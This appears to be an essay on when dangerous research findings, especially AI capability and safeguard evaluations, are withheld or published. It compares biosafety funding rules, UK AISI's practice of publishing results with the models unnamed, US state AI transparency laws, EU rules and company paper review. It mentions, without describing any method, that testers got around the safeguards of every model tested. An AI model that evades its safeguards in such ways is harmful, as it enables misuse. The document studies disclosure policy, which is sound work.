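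The directive does not cover most AI safety research, because companies fund it and treat it as their property. Classification also works poorly for unexpected findings. Suppose a university team starts a harmless study of chatbots and discovers a way to get weapons advice from all of them. If the funding agency classified the result, the team could no longer share it with the engineers who would have to fix the chatbots, unless they had security clearance. Without classification, the agency could ask the team to delay publication but generally could not require it to.

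### Biology: stopping the experiment

The dispute over the bird flu papers began after the experiments had finished, when the only choice left was what to publish. American policy has since moved the decision to an earlier stage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, new rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace them within 120 days.

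Reason reported in September 2025 that the deadline had passed without a new policy. The administration released one almost eleven months late, on 28 July 2026 (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society. Those consequences can include an information hazard, so officials can count the danger of publishing a result as a reason not to fund the experiment.

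Harder cases go through several reviewers:

1. The lead researcher judges whether the work might fall under the ban and confirms the answer in writing.
2. If it might, a committee at the researcher's institution helps to assess the risks and benefits and to plan safeguards.
3. A single national review body examines the plan, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
4. The funding agency decides.

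The national body has to name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish a yearly report on its recommendations that leaves out sensitive details. The report should help outsiders judge whether the body is too strict or too lenient, but the policy does not describe how a rejected researcher could appeal. In *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House complained that earlier rules had lacked transparency. Yet reviewers do not have to weigh transparency or public trust in a particular case.

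The penalties encourage caution because a researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose current federal funding and access to new life sciences grants for up to five years. Nobody faces a similar penalty for abandoning a safe and useful experiment. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that ASM, the main American society of microbiologists, objected that the broad categories could impede the response to future outbreaks.

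Stopping an experiment avoids the trust problems of withholding its results, because there is no result to hide. This approach would work less well for AI, because a model that can help with an attack has that ability whether or not anyone tests it, while a more transmissible virus does not exist until somebody makes it. Banning dangerous-capability evaluations would leave the danger in place and keep the developer from finding out about it.

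The biology policy mostly exempts research done entirely on computers, unless it involves a country or organisation that the government considers a threat. A team could therefore use AI to design a dangerous virus without breaking the policy, though the rules would apply once the team sought federal money to build the virus. The White House science office will set up a group to monitor such work.

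### Which results UK AISI publishes

In early 2024, UK AISI said it would keep the details of its testing methods confidential so that developers could not manipulate the tests. It also said it would publish selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national-security information.

In May 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute published test results for five models but identified them only by colour. In December 2025, it reported that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tested, although finding one took about 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier. The institute did not publish the methods, so readers could learn that safeguards were improving but still failed without attackers learning much.

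Leaving out the models' names harms the public more. A hospital choosing a chatbot can't tell which of the five had the weakest safeguards, and an outside researcher can't repeat a test on an unnamed model. UK AISI has a reason to withhold the names, because it has no power to demand models before release, and a company that expected a bad public grade might stop volunteering its models. Withholding the names protects the institute's access more than it prevents misuse, and the public might object more to that kind of secrecy.

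UK AISI sometimes names the models it tests, as in its joint report with CAISI on Kimi K3. The developer was about to let anyone download the model, so the testers did not need the developer's continued cooperation to check their results.

Outsiders can request UK AISI's documents under the Freedom of Information Act because the institute is part of a government department. Officials who refuse on grounds of national security or commercial harm must weigh the public interest in withholding the document against the public interest in releasing it. Someone who disagrees with the result can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. The public interest in disclosure can include accountability and confidence in government, so this test comes closer than most to considering how withholding affects trust. However, people have to know or guess that a document exists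 before they can ask for it.

### What companies must publish by law

Three American states have passed laws requiring developers to publish information about the safety of their most powerful models. California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The governor of Illinois signed the third law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

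*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), a state law, places its strictest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and respond to them. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of any third-party evaluators.

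| Rule | What the public gets | Who outside the company can see more |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The framework and summaries of risk assessments | A state office gets summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | A state office gets summaries of risks from internal use |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit report with redactions | An independent auditor gets the unredacted documents |
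| EU code of practice | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The EU's AI Office gets the full framework and model reports |

In California, a developer may redact a required document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same redaction clause.

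California's legislature found that public trust in AI "would significantly benefit" from more information about advanced models, but the law's redaction clause doesn't require developers to weigh that benefit. If a passage contains a minor trade secret and also shows that a model is dangerous, the developer can remove the secret without showing that secrecy matters more than the public's need to know. Redactions must still be "necessary", so a developer that can protect the secret by removing one number has no obvious right to delete the whole page.

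Developers decide for themselves whether their redactions meet this test. A reader who thinks a redaction is unjustified has no right to challenge it, and New York's law expressly gives private citizens no right to sue. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but even $3 million is at most 0.6 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be fined. The duty to explain redactions applies only to documents that the law requires, so it probably does not cover an outside assessment such as METR's.

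The rules leave the largest gap in public information about models that developers use internally, which outsiders already know least about. Developers must regularly send California and New York summaries of the risks from these models, but both states exempt the summaries from their public records laws. The public will instead get a yearly state report with anonymous, combined information about serious incidents. Because the states exempted whole categories of documents in advance, citizens cannot argue for the release of a particular one, as they can in Britain.

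Secrecy may make companies more willing to write frankly to the states. But companies have to file the summaries anyway, so the states could have let a court decide disputed requests without relying on the companies' goodwill.

### An auditor with the full text

The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to check whether a developer follows its published framework. Illinois tries to fix this with independent verification, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls a significant new requirement because earlier laws relied on documents that developers wrote themselves.

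The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an engrossed version from before the bill's final passage, would require large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law, but the developer could require the auditor to read them at its own offices and could restrict note-taking and copying.

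The audit would cover the whole section of the bill that contains the redaction clause, so an auditor could check whether the company had redacted only what was necessary, as METR did for five passages in March 2026.

This arrangement has weaknesses. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a poor framework could still pass. The developer would also publish the auditor's report "with appropriate redactions", and could remove some of the evidence behind a criticism of its earlier redactions. The engrossed text lets the state see the report on request, but with the same redactions. A later version of the bill kept the yearly audits and the requirement to publish the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

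The European Union relies more on its regulator, the AI Office. Under the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, companies that sign send the office their full safety framework and a report on each of their most powerful models. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

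European officials may therefore learn more than Californian officials do, although the companies may tell European citizens less than they tell Californians. This works well for people who trust the AI Office. Those who don't can request documents under the EU's access rules and challenge a refusal in court, but commercial harm is a recognised reason to refuse.

### Review before publication

Companies also decide which of their researchers' papers to release. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review. Current and former researchers described a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI and more approval steps. One said the company was unlikely to publish a paper that made its Gemini model look worse than a competitor's. The newspaper also reported that the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because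 it might look like retaliation. A person close to Google DeepMind denied that the company blocked security papers and said it gave other companies time to fix flaws before publication.

The accounts came from unnamed people and describe only some of the company's decisions, but they show why outsiders are suspicious of internal review. The same managers consider misuse, competition and reputation, and a researcher whose paper is never published often can't tell the public which of these affected the decision.

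In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues recommend that AI companies set up Catastrophic Risk Review Boards, with members from their safety and security teams. Researchers would answer a questionnaire about serious risks before publishing a paper or sharing a model. The company would store and date withheld findings in private repositories, so scientists could later prove who discovered something first.

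Wasil and colleagues point out that a company can release a withheld finding later but cannot take back a published one. This is a good reason to pause when the danger is uncertain. But a late release does not undo the harm people suffered for lack of warning, or the distrust that follows when they learn how long the company knew. Safety and security staff are also likely to be quicker to notice the danger of publishing than the needs of outside scientists. A board could include an outsider whose job is to argue for disclosure, and let researchers appeal to someone who does not manage them.

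Journals and conferences act later still. In 2003, a group of 32 journal editors urged colleagues to withhold data that could help someone make biological weapons, but also to include enough detail for others to verify the work (Park, *New standards for publication of sensitive research*). These aims conflict when other scientists need the dangerous detail to verify the work. At ASM's journals, staff flag risky papers at several stages, and a chief editor and other experts weigh the risks and benefits (Medical Xpress, *Virologists call for rational discourse on gain of function research*, 2023). The bioethicist Resnik argues that journals should be more open about how they review dual-use research.

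AI conferences have limited control over the spread of dual-use research. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, asked authors to describe the effects of their work on society and rejected four papers on ethical grounds after consulting ethics advisers. But AI researchers often post a paper online before a conference accepts it. When they do, a rejection denies them recognition but doesn't keep the paper from people who want to misuse it. Review by the researchers' own employer happens earlier and so can prevent more harm, but outsiders see less of it.

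### Whom do researchers trust to decide?

Many AI researchers support pre-publication review in principle. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a September and October 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or another leading conference. Of these, 59 per cent agreed that institutions should practise pre-publication review for work with some chance of doing harm, including 20 per cent who strongly agreed.

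The survey is weaker support for secrecy than it seems. Its question described a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing and did not ask who should be able to veto a paper. Only 17 per cent of the people contacted took part, and they were more likely than the rest to work at universities. The survey also took place while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, long before chatbots had hundreds of millions of users.

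No later survey of similar size appears to have repeated the question. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 found that about 70 per cent wanted AI safety research prioritised more, close to the 68 per cent in 2019. Researchers can want more safety research and still disagree about who should be allowed to read it, so the result does not show whether support for review has changed.

Zhang and colleagues also asked which parts of a study researchers must always share. 84 per cent of respondents included a general description of the methods, but only 22 per cent included the trained model. Most researchers would therefore accept some limits, but publishing a conclusion without describing how it was reached would break a norm that a large majority support.

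The choice of reviewer matters too, because scientists and the public trust different institutions. On a scale from 0 to 3, researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the US military to manage AI in the public interest at 0.73. A 2018 survey of the American public gave it 1.56. The United Nations got 1.74 from researchers in all countries but 1.06 from the American public. A military review might reassure many voters but alarm the scientists whose cooperation it needs, while an international panel might do the opposite. A joint panel could help, provided its members could publish separate opinions.

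### One finding, five choices

In this example with invented numbers, testers ask 200 novices to attempt one step of a dangerous five-step task, and half of them use an AI model. Of the 100 people without the model, 20 complete the step, compared with 40 of the 100 who use it, so the model doubles the success rate.

The danger depends on the other four steps. If novices complete each of those 90 per cent of the time, and success at each step is independent, the chance of completing the whole task rises from

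0.9^4 × 0.2 ≈ 13% to 0.9^4 × 0.4 ≈ 26%.

If they complete each of the other steps only 10 per cent of the time, their chance of success rises from about 2 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. The model's help doubles the chance in both cases, but it matters far more when this step was the main obstacle. Telling the public which step the model helps with could therefore be more dangerous than telling them how much it helps.

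| Choice | What outsiders can check | Cost in security | Cost in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Nearly everything, if they can use the same model | Attackers learn the step and the method | Usually low, though readers may see flaws in the work |
| Conclusions without the method | The figures, but not whether the test was realistic | Attackers learn that the model helps | Some suspicion about what is missing |
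| Delay | Everything later, if the model is still available | Defenders outside the small informed group must wait | Low with a fixed date, higher if the date keeps moving |
| Independent review and a public statement | The reviewer's powers, reasoning and past record | One more group could leak the details | Depends on whether people trust the reviewer |
| Silence | Nothing | Attackers learn nothing from the testers, but neither do defenders | None at first, then possibly severe |

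If the testers publish the size of each group along with their conclusions, an outside statistician could calculate that the model raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 32. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. But outsiders could not tell whether the testers had chosen an unusually easy version of the step or given the novices poor instructions.

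Delaying publication carries a risk particular to AI. Companies often replace models, so the one studied may be unavailable when the full paper appears. Scientists could then read the method but not repeat the test. A developer could prevent this by promising to keep the old model available to approved researchers until some months after publication.

A reviewer can read the method immediately, while the model still exists, and judge whether the step was realistic. The public statement should explain what the reviewer saw and whether anyone could have stopped the reviewer from disagreeing.

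Testers might reasonably stay silent for a few days while they check for mistakes. After that, their silence leaves the model's other users and nearby institutions unable to prepare.

The testers could combine these choices. If the developer can repair the model on its own computers, the testers could tell the developer immediately, let an outside reviewer read everything, and publish the overall result once the repair works. They would still withhold the instructions for the step if another model could help with it. If people can download the model, waiting for a repair makes little sense, and the testers would instead have to ask whether a delay would give other defenders, such as companies that sell dangerous materials, time to act.

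### Putting trust into the calculation

The earlier framework for comparing what attackers and defenders gain leaves trust out, but an institution can include part of it by asking whether people will act on its next warning. Suppose that publishing the method would add 2 units of expected harm. Withholding it would make some readers suspicious, and the share of organisations that act on the agency's next warning would fall from 80 to 75 per cent. If that warning could prevent 100 units of harm when everyone acted on it, the loss of trust would cost

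(0.80 − 0.75) × 100 = 5 units.

Withholding would then do more harm than publishing. If the share fell by 1 percentage point, the loss would be 1 unit, and withholding would be better. The two choices would do equal harm if the share fell by 2 points.

Nobody has measured how much redacting an AI report changes the response to a later warning, so an agency would have to guess. The calculation also omits other reasons to value trust, such as citizens' right to judge their government. It is still useful because the agency has to state its guess, which a reviewer can question, whereas the existing rules let officials assume that distrust does no harm without saying so.

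### Does partial disclosure only look open?

Critics of partial disclosure argue that it can mislead people more than silence does. A long safety report looks like proof of responsible behaviour, but its author may have chosen which results to include. In *Beyond the binary*, the Centre for Future Generations objects that outsiders cannot verify whether companies follow their safety frameworks or whether the frameworks work. It gives the example of Meta, which released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment of them under its own framework.

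The laws do not fully address this complaint. A developer can meet much of its duty to publish with summaries it wrote itself, and readers may not realise how little a summary lets them check. People were too trusting of blank reports in the laboratory game, which suggests this is a real danger. But the blacked-out passages in the plane crash documents made readers harder to reassure. Visible gaps seem to make people more careful, so a developer that rewrites a page to hide a gap may mislead them more than one that blacks out a paragraph.

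The best reply to the critics is that even a partial statement commits a company to a claim, which gives investigators much more to test than silence would. METR could show that Anthropic had understated its progress only because the company had published a figure to compare with the private one. Under California's law, a misleading statement can also bring a penalty, and the developer must keep the unredacted text for five years, so investigators can later compare it with the published version.

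This reply depends on someone outside the company eventually reading the full text and being free to publish a disagreement. California's law preserves the evidence but does not guarantee such a reader. Illinois provides one, the auditor, although the developer redacts the report. The Illinois audit would be much more convincing if the law required the developer to publish, without redactions, the auditor's one-sentence answer to whether each redaction was necessary.
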